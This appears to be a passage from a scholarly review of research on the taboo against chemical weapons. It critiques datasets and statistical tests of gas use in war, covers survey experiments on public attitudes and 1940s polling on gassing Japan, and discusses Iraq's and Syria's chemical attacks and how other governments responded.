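Historians can use archives to explain a few decisions well, most of them from the Second World War. Political scientists have tried to compare all the wars of the twentieth century to see whether gas was used less often where the norm against it was strong or where the enemy could retaliate.

### A dataset on the laws of war

Most of this work relies on one dataset, from Morrow and Jo's *Compliance with the Laws of War* (2006), which grades how well states in interstate wars kept the rules on nine subjects, including gas, prisoners and the treatment of civilians. The unit is the directed pair, so in a war between A and B, A's conduct towards B and B's conduct towards A are graded separately. Grades run from 1, for no violations, to 4, for so many violations that compliance meant little.

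*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) reports that states have generally followed the chemical weapons treaties, have generally failed to respect limits on targeting civilians, and have a mixed record on prisoners. *Assessing Variation across Issues* (Morrow 2014) links such differences to how much scope individuals have to break a rule. A soldier acting alone can shoot a prisoner but can't fire gas shells he hasn't been issued, so a government that wants to refrain from using gas can usually make its army refrain too.

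Morrow also thinks treaties work largely through reciprocity. His *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to the conduct of other governments. Italy in 1935 and Iraq in 1983 fit this pattern, since both were dictatorships that used chemical weapons after joining the Geneva Protocol. If he is right about reciprocity, a treaty restrains states partly by making retaliation more predictable, so a test that treats norms and deterrence as competing explanations will have trouble separating their effects.

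### Norms against deterrence

In 2019 Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar published such a test in the Nonproliferation Review. They took their wars from the Correlates of War project, a standard list, and divided each one into directed pairs of opposing states and then into years, so a three-year war between two states gave six observations. They used Morrow and Jo's grades to identify who had used gas on whom.

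The explanatory side was harder to measure. They built two measures of norm strength, which they described as experimental, and collected data on military and industrial power, alliances, democracy and the ability to make nuclear weapons. Factor analysis, a technique that condenses several related measures into a few scores, reduced the number of variables. They then used logistic regression, which in simplified form looks like this:

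log(p / (1 − p)) = c + β₁N + β₂D

Here p is the chance that one state uses chemical weapons against the other in a given year, N is the strength of the norm and D is the strength of deterrence. A negative β₁ means chemical attacks were rarer when the norm was stronger. The three authors concluded that, among states able to use chemical weapons, norms explain non-use better than deterrence.

Gas attacks are so rare that ordinary logistic regression broke down in one study of gas use in war. No democracy at war with another democracy used gas in the data, and when a category contains no events, the best-fitting coefficient is minus infinity. The study therefore used Firth's method, which gives a finite estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that none of 20 democratic pairs used gas and 23 of 180 other pairs did. In so simple a case, Firth's method amounts to adding half an observation to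 every cell. The odds of gas use become 0.5 to 20.5 for democratic pairs and 23.5 to 157.5 for the rest, a ratio of about 0.16. This is a respectable way to handle the problem, but the ratio is above zero only because the method adds half a gas attack to the democratic pairs.

### The recount

Kovačević and his colleagues wrote that the dataset contained 222 cases of chemical weapons use in interstate wars between 1900 and 2000. Allison and Herzog (2019), in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, re-examined the data and found that 222 was the number of directed pairs of states at war, most of which had not used gas.

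| What the entries contain | Directed pairs |
|---|---|
| All pairs of states at war | 222 |
| No violations | 173 |
| Minor violations only | 3 |
| Too little information to grade | 17 |
| Major or many violations, the study's threshold for use | 29 |
| Of those 29, entries that are not confirmed gas attacks | 6 |
| Remaining gas attacks | 23 |
| – in the First World War | 18 |
| – in Italy's war in Ethiopia and Japan's in China | 3 |
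| – in the Iran–Iraq War | 2 |

Morrow and Jo graded chemical and biological weapons together, and some other banned weapons also ended up in the category. Of the six discarded entries, three concern exploding or expanding bullets and two concern biological weapons, which Bolivia tried to use against Paraguay in 1932 and Japan used against Soviet troops in 1939. The last lists a German gas attack on Soviet forces in 1945, but the historian cited for it states that Germany did not use gas.

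The wrong total may not have affected the regression, which could still have scored the 173 clean pairs correctly as non-use. The six bad entries are more serious because they make up a fifth of the supposed events. Historians also still dispute one of the remaining 23, Iran's alleged use of gas on Iraq. The dataset stops in 1990, so it leaves out the Gulf War, in which Iraq had chemical weapons but did not use them on a much stronger enemy.

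### Why 23 events are really about four

Eighteen of the 23 gas attacks come from one war, and they were not eighteen separate decisions. Once Germany had used chlorine and the Allies had replied, gas spread to most of the armies that could get it. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information such a cluster holds:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of observations and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The 18 pairs are equivalent to about 1.9 independent observations if ρ is 0.5, and about 1.1 if ρ is 0.9.

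The choice of unit can change the historical trend. Counting pairs, there were 18 gas users in the 28 years before the Geneva Protocol took effect in 1928 and 5 in the 63 years from 1928 to 1990, an eightfold decline from about 6.4 to 0.8 per decade. Counting wars, there was one gas war in the earlier period and three in the later one, a slight rise from about 0.4 to 0.5 per decade.

Counting by war is also misleading, because it gives Italy's invasion of Ethiopia the same weight as the First World War and reduces European restraint in 1939–45, the strongest evidence for the norm, to a single war without gas. With so few events, a conclusion that depends on the unit of counting is fragile.

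Since most gas attacks came near the start of the twentieth century, any quantity that rose afterwards will seem to have reduced them. Membership of the Geneva Protocol rose, but so did the number of tanks and television sets. If a study also measures the strength of the norm by the share of states that have joined a treaty, every pair of states at war in the same year gets the same score, so thousands of observations add little to what a graph of treaty membership would show.

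Allison and Herzog think that gas had largely become obsolete in wars between states decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Much like the historian Bret Devereaux, they argue that modern soldiers have protective equipment and that armies have learned since the First World War to spread out and keep moving. Gas was used again in the Iran–Iraq War, which brought back a long static front and massed infantry assaults. Allison and Herzog object that the 2019 study assumed every capable state would use gas unless a taboo or a threat stopped it.

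The obsolescence explanation fits all four gas wars, since Ethiopian and Chinese soldiers had little protection even where the front moved. But a theory about opportunity must also explain why armies sometimes had the opportunity to use gas and did not. From 1951 to 1953 the front in Korea was nearly static. The United States had large stocks of gas and had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and its opponents had little gas of their own, though their Soviet ally had plenty. The Americans still used no lethal gas. Price and Tannenwald would add that stigma helped to make gas obsolete by keeping armies from developing it. In that case the norm would strengthen as gas became more obsolete, and a regression on four gas wars can hardly separate their effects.

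### Gas in civil wars

Allison and Herzog then compiled their own table of chemical weapons users from 1900 to 2019. They counted each government or armed group once per conflict, at its first verified and deliberate use, so an army that gassed six allied enemies in one conflict appears once. They left out attacks that nobody could attribute, attacks by lone individuals, and primitive weapons such as poisoned arrows.

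The table's latest entries for chemical weapons use between states are from the 1980s. Use within states has continued into this century, and most uses of the last eighty years involved attacks on civilians. The table also includes non-state users, among them Nakam, a group of Holocaust survivors who tried to poison Germans after the war, and the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Including unverified allegations would make the shift towards civil wars look even larger.

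The incidents in one of the lists used for the table, compiled by Johnston, differ greatly in scale. The list records 5,000 dead in the Iraqi attack on Halabja in 1988 and 16 in an attack with chemical grenades on the Turkish village of Ormancik in 1994. A count of first uses gives both attacks equal weight.

The table cannot show that the norm is weaker in civil wars, because it lists only those who used gas and not those who refrained. Most wars since 1945 have been civil wars, so most gas attacks would probably have shifted to civil wars even if the chance of gas use in any one war had stayed the same. Allison and Herzog have better support for their argument that a study of interstate wars alone misses most of the recent problem.

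Such a study also misses many of the older cases. *The history of chemical warfare*, an online teaching text, says that both France and Spain used gas against the Berber rebels in Morocco in the 1920s. This was not an interstate war, because the rebels had no recognised state. For the early part of the century, the Correlates of War project counts a country as a state only if Britain and France recognised it diplomatically. Its list of interstate wars therefore leaves out many of the people whom, on Price's account, the norm protected least, so a test that uses the list will probably make the norm look stronger than it was.

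### Do nuclear weapons replace gas?

Other researchers have studied why governments acquire chemical weapons. Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, found that states seeking one kind of weapon of mass destruction tend to seek the others too. Once they have nuclear weapons, however, they lose interest in chemical and biological ones, and some give up those they have.

If that is true, it supports the deterrence explanation, because a government that keeps gas to frighten its enemies needs it less once it has nuclear weapons, which are more frightening. Stigma would not explain the pattern, since gas is equally disgraceful whether or not its owner has a nuclear bomb. However, the result is about owning gas, and a government may give up its stocks for reasons that have little to do with why it never used them.

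The finding has not held up well. Poor Toulabi (2021) reran the analysis in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, a doctoral dissertation at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Horowitz and Narang had used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country without a programme will start one in a given year. Its results are ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratio for the effect of having nuclear weapons on starting a chemical programme was about 0.00000014, which would make nuclear states some seven million times less likely to start one.

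A ratio that small usually means a category is empty. Every nuclear state in the data already had chemical weapons when it acquired nuclear ones, so none could start a chemical programme afterwards. Many kept their chemical weapons for years after that. When Poor Toulabi substituted his own data, the ratio rose to 2.4, or 1.4 after allowing for wealth, alliances and other influences, and neither figure differed reliably from 1.

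He also disputes the list of countries. Horowitz and Narang counted 33 states as pursuing chemical weapons and 31 as possessing them at some time between 1945 and 2000, relying largely on US government claims that often came without evidence. Eight of their countries, including Peru and Thailand, have the same dates, 1988 to 1993, which seem more likely to reflect the years an official list was in use than eight programmes starting and stopping together. Such errors also affect studies of use, which would wrongly treat these countries as having refrained from chemical attack.

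In the corrected analysis, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were about a tenth as likely as other states to start a chemical weapons programme. This gives some support to the view that the norm against these weapons works, but the treaty opened for signature only in 1993 and the analysis ends in 2000. Governments that want chemical weapons are also less likely to join, so membership may reflect their intentions more than it changes them.

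### What a better test would need

A better study would list the belligerents that had usable gas, in civil as well as interstate wars, and record one decision for each belligerent in each war. Unlike Allison and Herzog's table, it would include those that held back. Researchers would score the military opportunity in each case by whether the front was static, whether the targets had masks, and what gas could do that other available weapons could not. They would base the scores on maps, equipment records and staff studies, without letting the outcome influence them. They could then compare Korea in 1952 with the Iran–Iraq front in 1984, where the opportunity was similar but the outcome differed.

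Statistical studies need a separate measure of the threat of retaliation that includes allies, since fear of German retaliation in Europe kept the United States from using gas in the Pacific. They should also record whether the attacker regards the victims as civilised, because Price's theory predicts less restraint when the attacker does not.

Even then the numbers would be small. A rough rule in statistics is to have about ten events for every explanatory variable. By that rule, 23 gas-using pairs would be enough for two variables, and four gas wars would be too few for even one. Adding civil wars and armed groups would help, and *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) shows that such data can be collected. It compares 140 insurgent groups active between 1998 and 2012 to examine why a few sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons when most did not.

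Poor Toulabi used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small numbers of cases that looks for combinations of conditions that always lead to the same result. He found more than one route to a chemical weapons programme. Some governments faced a rival that was stronger or already had such weapons, and others faced unrest at home without a serious threat from abroad. A regression that averages over all countries could easily miss both routes. Membership of the CWC was enough by itself to end possession, but this is nearly true by definition because members must destroy their stocks.

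Including civil wars would also add less reliable evidence. Investigators confirmed gas attacks in Syria because they had a mandate and could obtain samples, but the OPCW has opened no inquiry into the allegations against Sudan's army. A dataset limited to proven attacks will therefore tend to record gas use where inspectors have been able to work.

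## Surveys and experiments on attitudes to chemical weapons

Few governments have ever had gas, a good opportunity to use it and a reason to hesitate, so there are too few cases for much statistical analysis of wars. In surveys, researchers can put the same choice to thousands of people, change one detail at random and see whether the answers change. But the respondents do not make military decisions, and most have been Americans, with some Britons. The results are therefore better evidence of how strongly the public in two democracies dislikes gas than of how leaders decide whether to use it.

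### Weapon type with everything else equal

*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment, in which people judge options whose features vary at random. The respondents were 1,046 American adults recruited in January 2023 through Prolific, an online survey panel, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. They read that Japan was fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States might strike a factory making weapons for enemy warships.

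Each strike had a Chinese or Russian target and used one of six weapon types. It had a 65% or 95% chance of destroying the factory and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Every respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and then chose one from each pair. Because these features were combined at random, the chemical strikes had on average the same success rates and death tolls as the conventional ones. Any difference in approval must therefore come from the weapon itself and whatever people associate with it.

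| Change in the strike | Effect on approval, in points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06 (too small to distinguish from zero) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
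| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

A conventional strike on a Russian factory with a 65% chance of success and "some" deaths scored 2.84. Adding up the effects gives 2.11 for the same strike with chemical weapons, and 2.27 for a conventional strike that killed "a massive amount of" people. Respondents disliked a chemical strike that killed some people slightly more than a conventional one that killed a massive number. Increasing the chemical strike's chance of success to 95% raises its score only to 2.29. Chemical weapons scored about 0.03 points higher than biological ones, nearly a tie.

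Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence on opinion. About 71% of respondents said the number of deaths was very important, and 58% said the same of the weapon. But the regression suggests the weapon mattered at least as much, and people may prefer to think they judge by the number of deaths.

Even when the stated death toll is the same, respondents may imagine different harm. Changing the toll from "some" to "a massive amount of" deaths lowered approval of a conventional strike by about 0.72 points but of a chemical strike by only 0.47. Allison and colleagues suggest that respondents already associate weapons like gas with indiscriminate killing, so they learn less from the higher toll. If so, part of the lower approval of chemical strikes reflects beliefs about harm rather than a dislike of gas itself. Alternatively, approval of chemical strikes may already have been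 near the bottom of the scale, with less room to fall.

Allison and colleagues also asked whether China would respond with a significant counterattack. About 88% of respondents expected one after a chemical strike and 87% after a conventional one, and they conclude that fear of retaliation does not explain the aversion. That goes a little too far, because they did not ask how bad the counterattack would be. Someone who expects bombs in return for bombs and gas in return for gas would give the same answer to both questions, yet have good reason to prefer bombs. Allison and colleagues themselves cite a 2013 study by Press, Sagan and Valentino, which traced Americans' opposition to nuclear strikes mainly to the fear of setting a precedent that would bring such strikes on the United States.

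### Why two surveys rank gas and nuclear weapons differently

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) found in *The lesser evil* that people objected more to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. They recruited 2,350 Americans and Britons, also through Prolific, and kept the 2,138 who could recall what they had just read. In their scenario, North Korea had invaded the South, and a coalition led by the United States and Britain was advancing into the North with 175,000 troops and taking heavy losses. The coalition's commander proposed strikes to force a surrender. A third of the respondents, chosen at random, read that the strikes would be conventional, a third that they would be nuclear and a third that they would be chemical.

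Of the respondents, 43% approved of bombing, 21% of nuclear strikes and 14% of chemical strikes. Raising the expected number of civilian deaths from 25,000–40,000 to 100,000–160,000 made no significant difference. Respondents approved less of chemical strikes than nuclear ones even though they expected nuclear weapons to kill more civilians.

| | Smetana and colleagues | Allison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
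| Date | April–May 2021 | January 2023 |
| Enemy | North Korea, no longer able to use its nuclear or chemical weapons | China or Russia, both with nuclear weapons |
| What each person judged | One strike | Twenty strikes in pairs, with six kinds of weapon |
| Soldiers on the respondent's side | Suffering heavy losses | Strike descriptions gave no losses |
| Least approved weapon | Nuclear second-lowest, chemical lowest | Nuclear lowest, biological and chemical just above it |

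The enemy's weapons probably explain much of the difference. A nuclear strike on Russia or China could lead to nuclear explosions in American cities, but Smetana and colleagues excluded that risk from their scenario. Allison and colleagues found that participants did not think a counterattack was more likely after a nuclear strike, but they did not ask how severe a counterattack would be after either a nuclear or a gas attack.

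The format probably matters too, because people who see nuclear weapons listed beside cyberattacks and conventional bombs are reminded of milder options, while people who see only a nuclear strike are not. The two teams also ran their studies at different times, one before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and one after. In December 2022, after months of Russian nuclear threats, 69% of Americans polled said they were anxious about a possible nuclear war. Nationality does not explain the difference in results, because the Americans in the 2021 sample also approved of gas less than of nuclear weapons.

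Allison and colleagues prefer another explanation: people link gas with "rogue" states, but the scenario in the study did not bring this to mind. The idea comes from a follow-up survey in which Smetana and colleagues asked 596 Americans and Britons to compare chemical and nuclear weapons. Most thought them equally unethical and barbaric. But more than twice as many linked rogue states with chemical weapons as with nuclear weapons, while 60% linked modern, powerful countries with nuclear weapons and 6% linked them with chemical weapons.

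This resembles Price's history, in which giving up gas became a mark of civilised countries and holding it a mark of pariahs. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the follow-up shows what people associate with each weapon, not whether those associations caused the disapproval, and Mandelbaum's inborn dread of poison would also make gas less acceptable than nuclear weapons. In the same survey, more people said nuclear use was the more serious breach of international law than said chemical use was, although both countries have accepted a treaty that expressly bans chemical weapons and neither has joined the one that bans nuclear weapons. If the Chemical Weapons Convention affects public opinion, it does not seem to do so by making people aware of the law.

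Attitudes to gas and to nuclear weapons differ by only seven percentage points in one experiment and by less than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale in the other. The gap between gas and ordinary bombs is about four times as large in each. Americans and Britons therefore seem to treat gas as different in kind from explosives. Whether they rate gas or nuclear weapons as worse depends on the scenario they are given.

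### Support that people hide

These surveys rely on people saying what they think, but some may approve of using gas and be unwilling to admit it, even online. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, call such people "insincere norm-holders", who support the ban in public because they fear what others would think of them. An ordinary poll counts them together with sincere opponents.

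A list experiment lets them answer without exposing themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people take part. Half of them, chosen at random, see four harmless statements about defence policy and report only how many they agree with, never which ones. Their average is 1.80. The other half see the same four statements and a fifth, that the United States should be willing to use chemical weapons in war. Their average is 2.05. Since the two halves should agree with the harmless statements equally often, the fifth statement must have added the difference:

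share who support gas = average for the long list − average for the short list = 2.05 − 1.80 = 0.25

Twenty-five percent of respondents support using chemical weapons, although nobody can tell which individuals do. If only 10% say so when asked directly, the other 15% are hiding their opinion.

Across three such experiments, Blair and colleagues estimated that between 10% and 17% of Americans misstate their view of chemical weapons when asked directly. In a summary published by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), they put hidden support at about 15% and open support at about 10%, or about a quarter of the public in total.

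The method is imprecise because the harmless statements add random variation to the answers. In the invented example, if individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063. The true share could then plausibly lie between 13% and 37%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Three experiments with similar results are therefore much more convincing than one.

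Careless answers can also inflate the estimate. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five, and the difference is counted as 50% support for gas. If a tenth of respondents did this and a tenth of the rest really supported gas, the estimate would be 14%. Surveys that ask directly about political violence have had similar trouble. Good Morning America reports that support for it fell sharply once researchers screened out inattentive people and described the violent acts in detail. Inattention may explain some of the hidden support for gas, though probably not all of it.

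Price could report only from private remarks that some people who condemn gas officially see little wrong with it. Blair and colleagues estimate how common such hidden support is. In the earlier inequality, hidden supporters fear punishment by others (s) but feel little aversion of their own (a). This fear can fade quickly if a president argues for gas or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 changes what is respectable to say. Blair and colleagues also point out that secret ballots let people act on views they would never state to a pollster.

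If people feel they must hide their support for chemical weapons, the norm against them arguably still has force. In 1915, by contrast, Germany openly defended gas as humane. About three-quarters of Americans reject chemical weapons even when nobody can trace their answers. That is a large majority, but it falls short of Tannenwald's idea of a taboo as something most people would not even consider.

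### Soldiers and civilians during the war with Japan

Modern surveys ask about hypothetical wars, but in 1944 the US Army asked soldiers about using gas in the war they were in. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (Blair and Horowitz, 2024) analyses this declassified survey of a representative sample of enlisted soldiers in Hawaii. Up to 91% supported using gas against Japan, but 67% wanted it only in retaliation, and 24% favoured using it first.

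The 91% figure understates the stigma. Roosevelt's declared policy was to retaliate, so two-thirds of the men were agreeing with their government. Only a quarter wanted to break the rule as people then understood it, even in a total war against an enemy that had gassed Chinese troops. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids retaliation as well, and by that standard the same answers would show almost no norm. The men were also in Hawaii, away from the fighting, and soldiers clearing caves on Iwo Jima might have answered differently.

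Troops who had breathed tear gas in basic training were less willing to use chemical weapons. Blair and Horowitz conclude that physically experiencing gas can strengthen the taboo even where little else supports it. Revulsion is a natural explanation, but the training also taught soldiers that masks work, which makes gas look less useful, and gave them some idea of what being gassed in return would feel like.

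The War Department's *What the Soldier Thinks* (1945), a monthly digest of army surveys, gives some support to these other readings. It reported on air service troops in the Pacific, who had to go through a gas chamber every month and wear a mask for half an hour a week. More than 80% felt they knew enough to protect themselves in a gas attack. About two-thirds thought it a distinct likelihood that Japan would use gas, so for many soldiers retaliation was a practical question. One man wanted drills with vomiting gas "to make a fellow know how important his mask is".

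Civilians were about as reluctant as soldiers. After the battle of Tarawa in late 1943, the New York Daily News declared "We Should Gas Japan", and a Washington paper printed "You Can Cook 'Em Better with Gas". Yet about 75% of Americans opposed using gas first, according to Bernstein's article in American Heritage. The pollster Gallup later asked people whether they would approve of using poison gas against the Japanese if it would shorten the war in the Pacific. According to the National WWII Museum, 75% disapproved in September 1944, 65% in March 1945 and 54% in June 1945. By mid-1945, about 40% approved.

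The question's wording favoured approval because it assumed that gas would work. A majority still disapproved, even after Okinawa and with an invasion of Japan expected. This is some of the better evidence that ordinary people felt an aversion to gas that went beyond doubts about its usefulness, although the museum notes that some feared retaliation.

The usual explanation for the 21-point fall in nine months is rising American casualties, which fits Dolan's argument that a taboo weakens when observing it seems to lead to the deaths of one's own soldiers. Germany's surrender may also have contributed by ending the risk of retaliation in Europe. About half of the fall came before the surrender, so it cannot be the whole cause, but by March many Americans could already see that Germany was nearly beaten.

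Two months after the June poll, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities and 10% disapproved, according to Gallup (2005). The difference between the polls is weak evidence that the public objected far more to gas than to the mass killing of civilians, because people in June were judging a proposal, whereas in August they were judging something their government had already done, which seemed to have won the war. Gallup itself links the high approval to Japan's surrender, and by 2005 approval had fallen to 57%. If Truman had used gas that autumn and Japan had surrendered soon afterwards, many who opposed it in June might well have approved.

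### What public opinion reveals about leaders' decisions

Officials in 1945 paid attention to public opinion. When Marshall proposed using gas, he conceded that opinion might be an obstacle. A secret army report included a warning that the government could not for long hide a decision to use gas behind "a framed incident", so someone had at least considered whether the public could be tricked into thinking Japan had used it first. Planners probably would not have considered this if they had thought the public would not care.

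But public opinion did not always push towards restraint. McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, wanted the policy on gas reconsidered partly because he expected public pressure to use it as casualties rose. Public opposition to gas restrained the government most in 1943 and 1944, when the danger of German retaliation was also restraining it, and was weakening by the summer of 1945, when that danger had gone. The opposition may have mattered more by causing delay. Roosevelt could not have given his public pledge of 1943 so easily if most Americans had wanted to use gas, and the pledge remained in place after his death.

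Experiments with officials also suggest that public opinion can influence them, though none of those that Allison and colleagues cite concerns gas. Chu and Recchia (2022) showed polling results to members of the British Parliament and found that this changed their views on an international question. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that military officers were more cautious about recommending force when the public opposed it. Smetana and others (2025) found that public preferences affected policymakers' willingness to support nuclear strikes. These experiments also measured officials' answers to questions rather than their actual decisions.

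Real decisions show that opposition makes a weapon politically harder to use but does not always stop its use. The Biden administration sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 despite controversy at home, and a plurality of Democrats came to support the decision. In *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Sukin, Allison and Herzog argue that norms make leaders defend such choices as necessary or exceptional. Using gas would presumably be politically harder for a president. More than two-thirds of the survey's respondents strongly supported banning chemical weapons, while less than a third strongly supported banning cluster munitions.

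Hypothetical scenarios leave out most of what would make a real decision hard. Respondents learn the chance of success and the likely deaths immediately, from a source they have no reason to doubt. In a war, the government, the press and the enemy would dispute those figures, and party leaders would tell their supporters what to think. The United States has also destroyed its declared chemical weapons, so a president who wanted to use gas would first have to rebuild an arsenal in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. No survey described here asked about that.

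The stakes also matter. Allison and colleagues did not tell respondents that American soldiers would die if the strike failed, although this was the consideration that moved Marshall and, probably, the public in 1945. They cite a 2017 experiment by Sagan and Valentino in which a majority of Americans would have backed nuclear strikes that killed two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Adding soldiers' lives to the list of features in the gas experiment would test Dolan's argument directly.

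Surveys also cannot easily show whether the public restrains governments or learns from them. Americans today have grown up in a country whose leaders condemn gas, and many may dislike it for that reason. In that case, public opinion would make the policy harder to reverse but would not explain how the restraint began. Leaders would have chosen it on other grounds, such as fear of retaliation or doubts about the value of gas.

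The governments that have used gas since 1918 are the hardest to study with surveys and experiments. Italy, Iraq and Syria were dictatorships when they used it, and Japan's army had largely escaped civilian control. Survey answers from Americans and Britons are a poor guide to what those governments feared from their own people. Their leaders could also profess the norm against chemical weapons without believing in it. Bashar al-Assad, whose forces used chemical weapons, told an interviewer that their use was "despicable" and a crime.

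## Chemical attacks since 1980: what they achieved and what they cost the attacker

Since 1980 only two governments have certainly used lethal gas on a large scale, Saddam Hussein's in Iraq and Bashar al-Assad's in Syria. Both attacked people who had few masks and little or no gas of their own. Deterrence theory and utility theory both predict this, so the two governments' wars are less useful for choosing between the theories than for estimating how much each government gained from gas and how severely other countries punished it.

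### Iraq's war with Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. By the summer of 1982 Iran had retaken most of its territory and gone on the attack, and for most of the next six years the front barely moved. Iran had about three times as many people, while Iraq had more tanks, aircraft and foreign credit. Iranian commanders sent massed infantry, including many volunteers with poor masks or none, against the defences around Basra in southern Iraq. Few armies since 1918 had had a better opportunity to use gas, and Iraq used sulfur mustard from 1983, tabun from 1984 and later sarin.

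Iraq eventually declared that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard, 600 tonnes of sarin and 140 tonnes of tabun in the Iran-Iraq war, roughly two-thirds of what it had produced. Iran officially attributes about 5,000 of its some 200,000 war deaths to gas. Tens of thousands of others survived with damaged lungs, eyes or skin, and many still needed treatment decades later.

Military historians mostly judge that gas helped Iraq but did not decide the war. The fighting over the Faw peninsula, at the southern end of the front, shows why its effect is hard to isolate. Iranian troops captured Faw in February 1986, and Iraq counterattacked for weeks, using a great deal of gas, but failed to retake it. In April 1988 Iraq attacked again, also with gas, and recovered the peninsula in about two days. By then Iraq had a larger, better-trained army and American intelligence on Iranian positions, and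 the Iranian garrison was thin and exhausted. Because Iraq used gas both times, these other changes probably mattered more, though gas may have made the second attack quicker and reduced Iraqi losses.

Iran's leaders gave gas more weight. In July 1988 Ayatollah Khomeini, the supreme leader, wrote to senior officials to explain why he was accepting a ceasefire. In the letter, which became public in 2006, he cited Iraq's extensive use of chemical weapons and Iran's lack of equipment to counter them. He had some reason to blame a banned weapon for a defeat with many causes, but he was not writing for the public. Fear of gas also spread to Tehran, which Iraq never gassed. When Iraqi missiles hit the city that spring, many residents left, partly because they thought the next missiles might carry chemicals.

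Iraq's 1988 victories fit badly with one part of the utility theory. Devereaux argues that gas hinders a fast advance, yet Iraq used it in its fastest offensives of the war. He was writing about the best modern armies, though, and Iraq was attacking a worn-out opponent.

On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in northern Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just taken. Researchers have collected the names of more than 3,200 of the dead, and the usual estimate is about 5,000, nearly all civilians. Over the following months Iraqi forces gassed dozens of Kurdish villages during a campaign in which they killed at least 50,000 Kurds, most of them by shooting. The gas served mainly to kill people in the villages and drive others out. The villagers could not retaliate, and the Iraqi state treated them as enemies inside its own borders.

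### How other governments reacted to Iraq

In March 1984 United Nations experts confirmed that mustard and tabun had been used in Iran. They did not name Iraq until March 1986, but there was no other plausible user, so governments could not credibly claim ignorance. Security Council resolutions 582, 612 and 620, passed between 1986 and 1988, asked both sides to respect the Geneva Protocol and did not accuse Iraq. Horschig and Tezcür blame this partly on the United States, which valued its relations with Iraq and held both countries responsible, although nobody had conclusive evidence of systematic Iranian use. The Council's president did issue a statement in March 1986 that named and condemned Iraqi forces, but no penalty followed.

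After Halabja and the attacks on the villages, the US Senate quickly passed a bill to impose sanctions on Iraq. The Reagan administration opposed it, and it never became law. During the war, Iraq faced few consequences beyond bad publicity and tighter export licensing for precursors.

The more serious consequences came later and for other reasons. The Security Council ordered Iraq to destroy its chemical weapons in 1991, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In 2010, an Iraqi court sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid, the commander of the campaign against the Kurds, to death for Halabja, seven years after an American-led invasion overthrew the government he served. A leader deciding whether to use gas in 1983 could not have foreseen either event. His expected punishment, in the inequality set out earlier, was close to zero, and he had good reason to think so after the first attacks went unpunished.

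Iran's conduct supports the stigma theory better than Iraq's does. Iran was losing thousands of men to gas, and the Geneva Protocol left it free to retaliate. Yet it built only a small chemical programme, late in the war, and used it little, if at all. Iranian officials have since said that Khomeini objected on religious grounds. But Iran also had little gas to use, and it had gained some sympathy as a victim that it would have lost by retaliating. The officials' account is plausible, but the effect of a religious objection is hard to separate from these practical reasons.

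### Ghouta and the red line

In August 2012, a year and a half into Syria's civil war, US President Barack Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons there would cross a "red line". *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, dates the first credible report of a chemical attack to that December. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack in Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's count and hundreds by other estimates.

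Obama prepared air strikes. The British parliament then voted against taking part, and he asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. In September he postponed the strikes, and the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed that Syria would surrender its chemical weapons. The Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of agents and precursors. Other countries removed and destroyed most of this stock, and Syria destroyed about 120 tonnes of one precursor on its own territory. It also declared 27 production facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified their destruction.

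Fear of American bombing probably made Assad give up a large chemical arsenal, although Obama's critics remember his red line as an empty threat. *Long Ignored* (Cross, 2017) recounts that Syria had built the arsenal to protect itself from Israel. The rebels could not have retaliated, so the pressure had to come from outside. The agreement had an obvious flaw, which was that Assad's government wrote the list of what it owned.

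Michelle Bentley, a British scholar of international relations, argues in her 2016 book *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* that the taboo did harm. In her account, politicians used it for their own aims, and the attention to gas distorted the response to the war and so made the war worse. The 2013 agreement illustrates her concern, because it required Assad's cooperation and so gave other governments a reason to keep dealing with him while his forces went on killing people with conventional weapons.

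Price had answered a similar complaint in 2013. He does not think dying from gas is necessarily worse than dying from a bullet. But the gas attacks brought outside action after about 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons had not, so he thought critics should build on the taboo against gas instead of resenting its special status. To show that the taboo did harm, they would have to show that governments would otherwise have done more about the conventional killing, and he saw no evidence of this.

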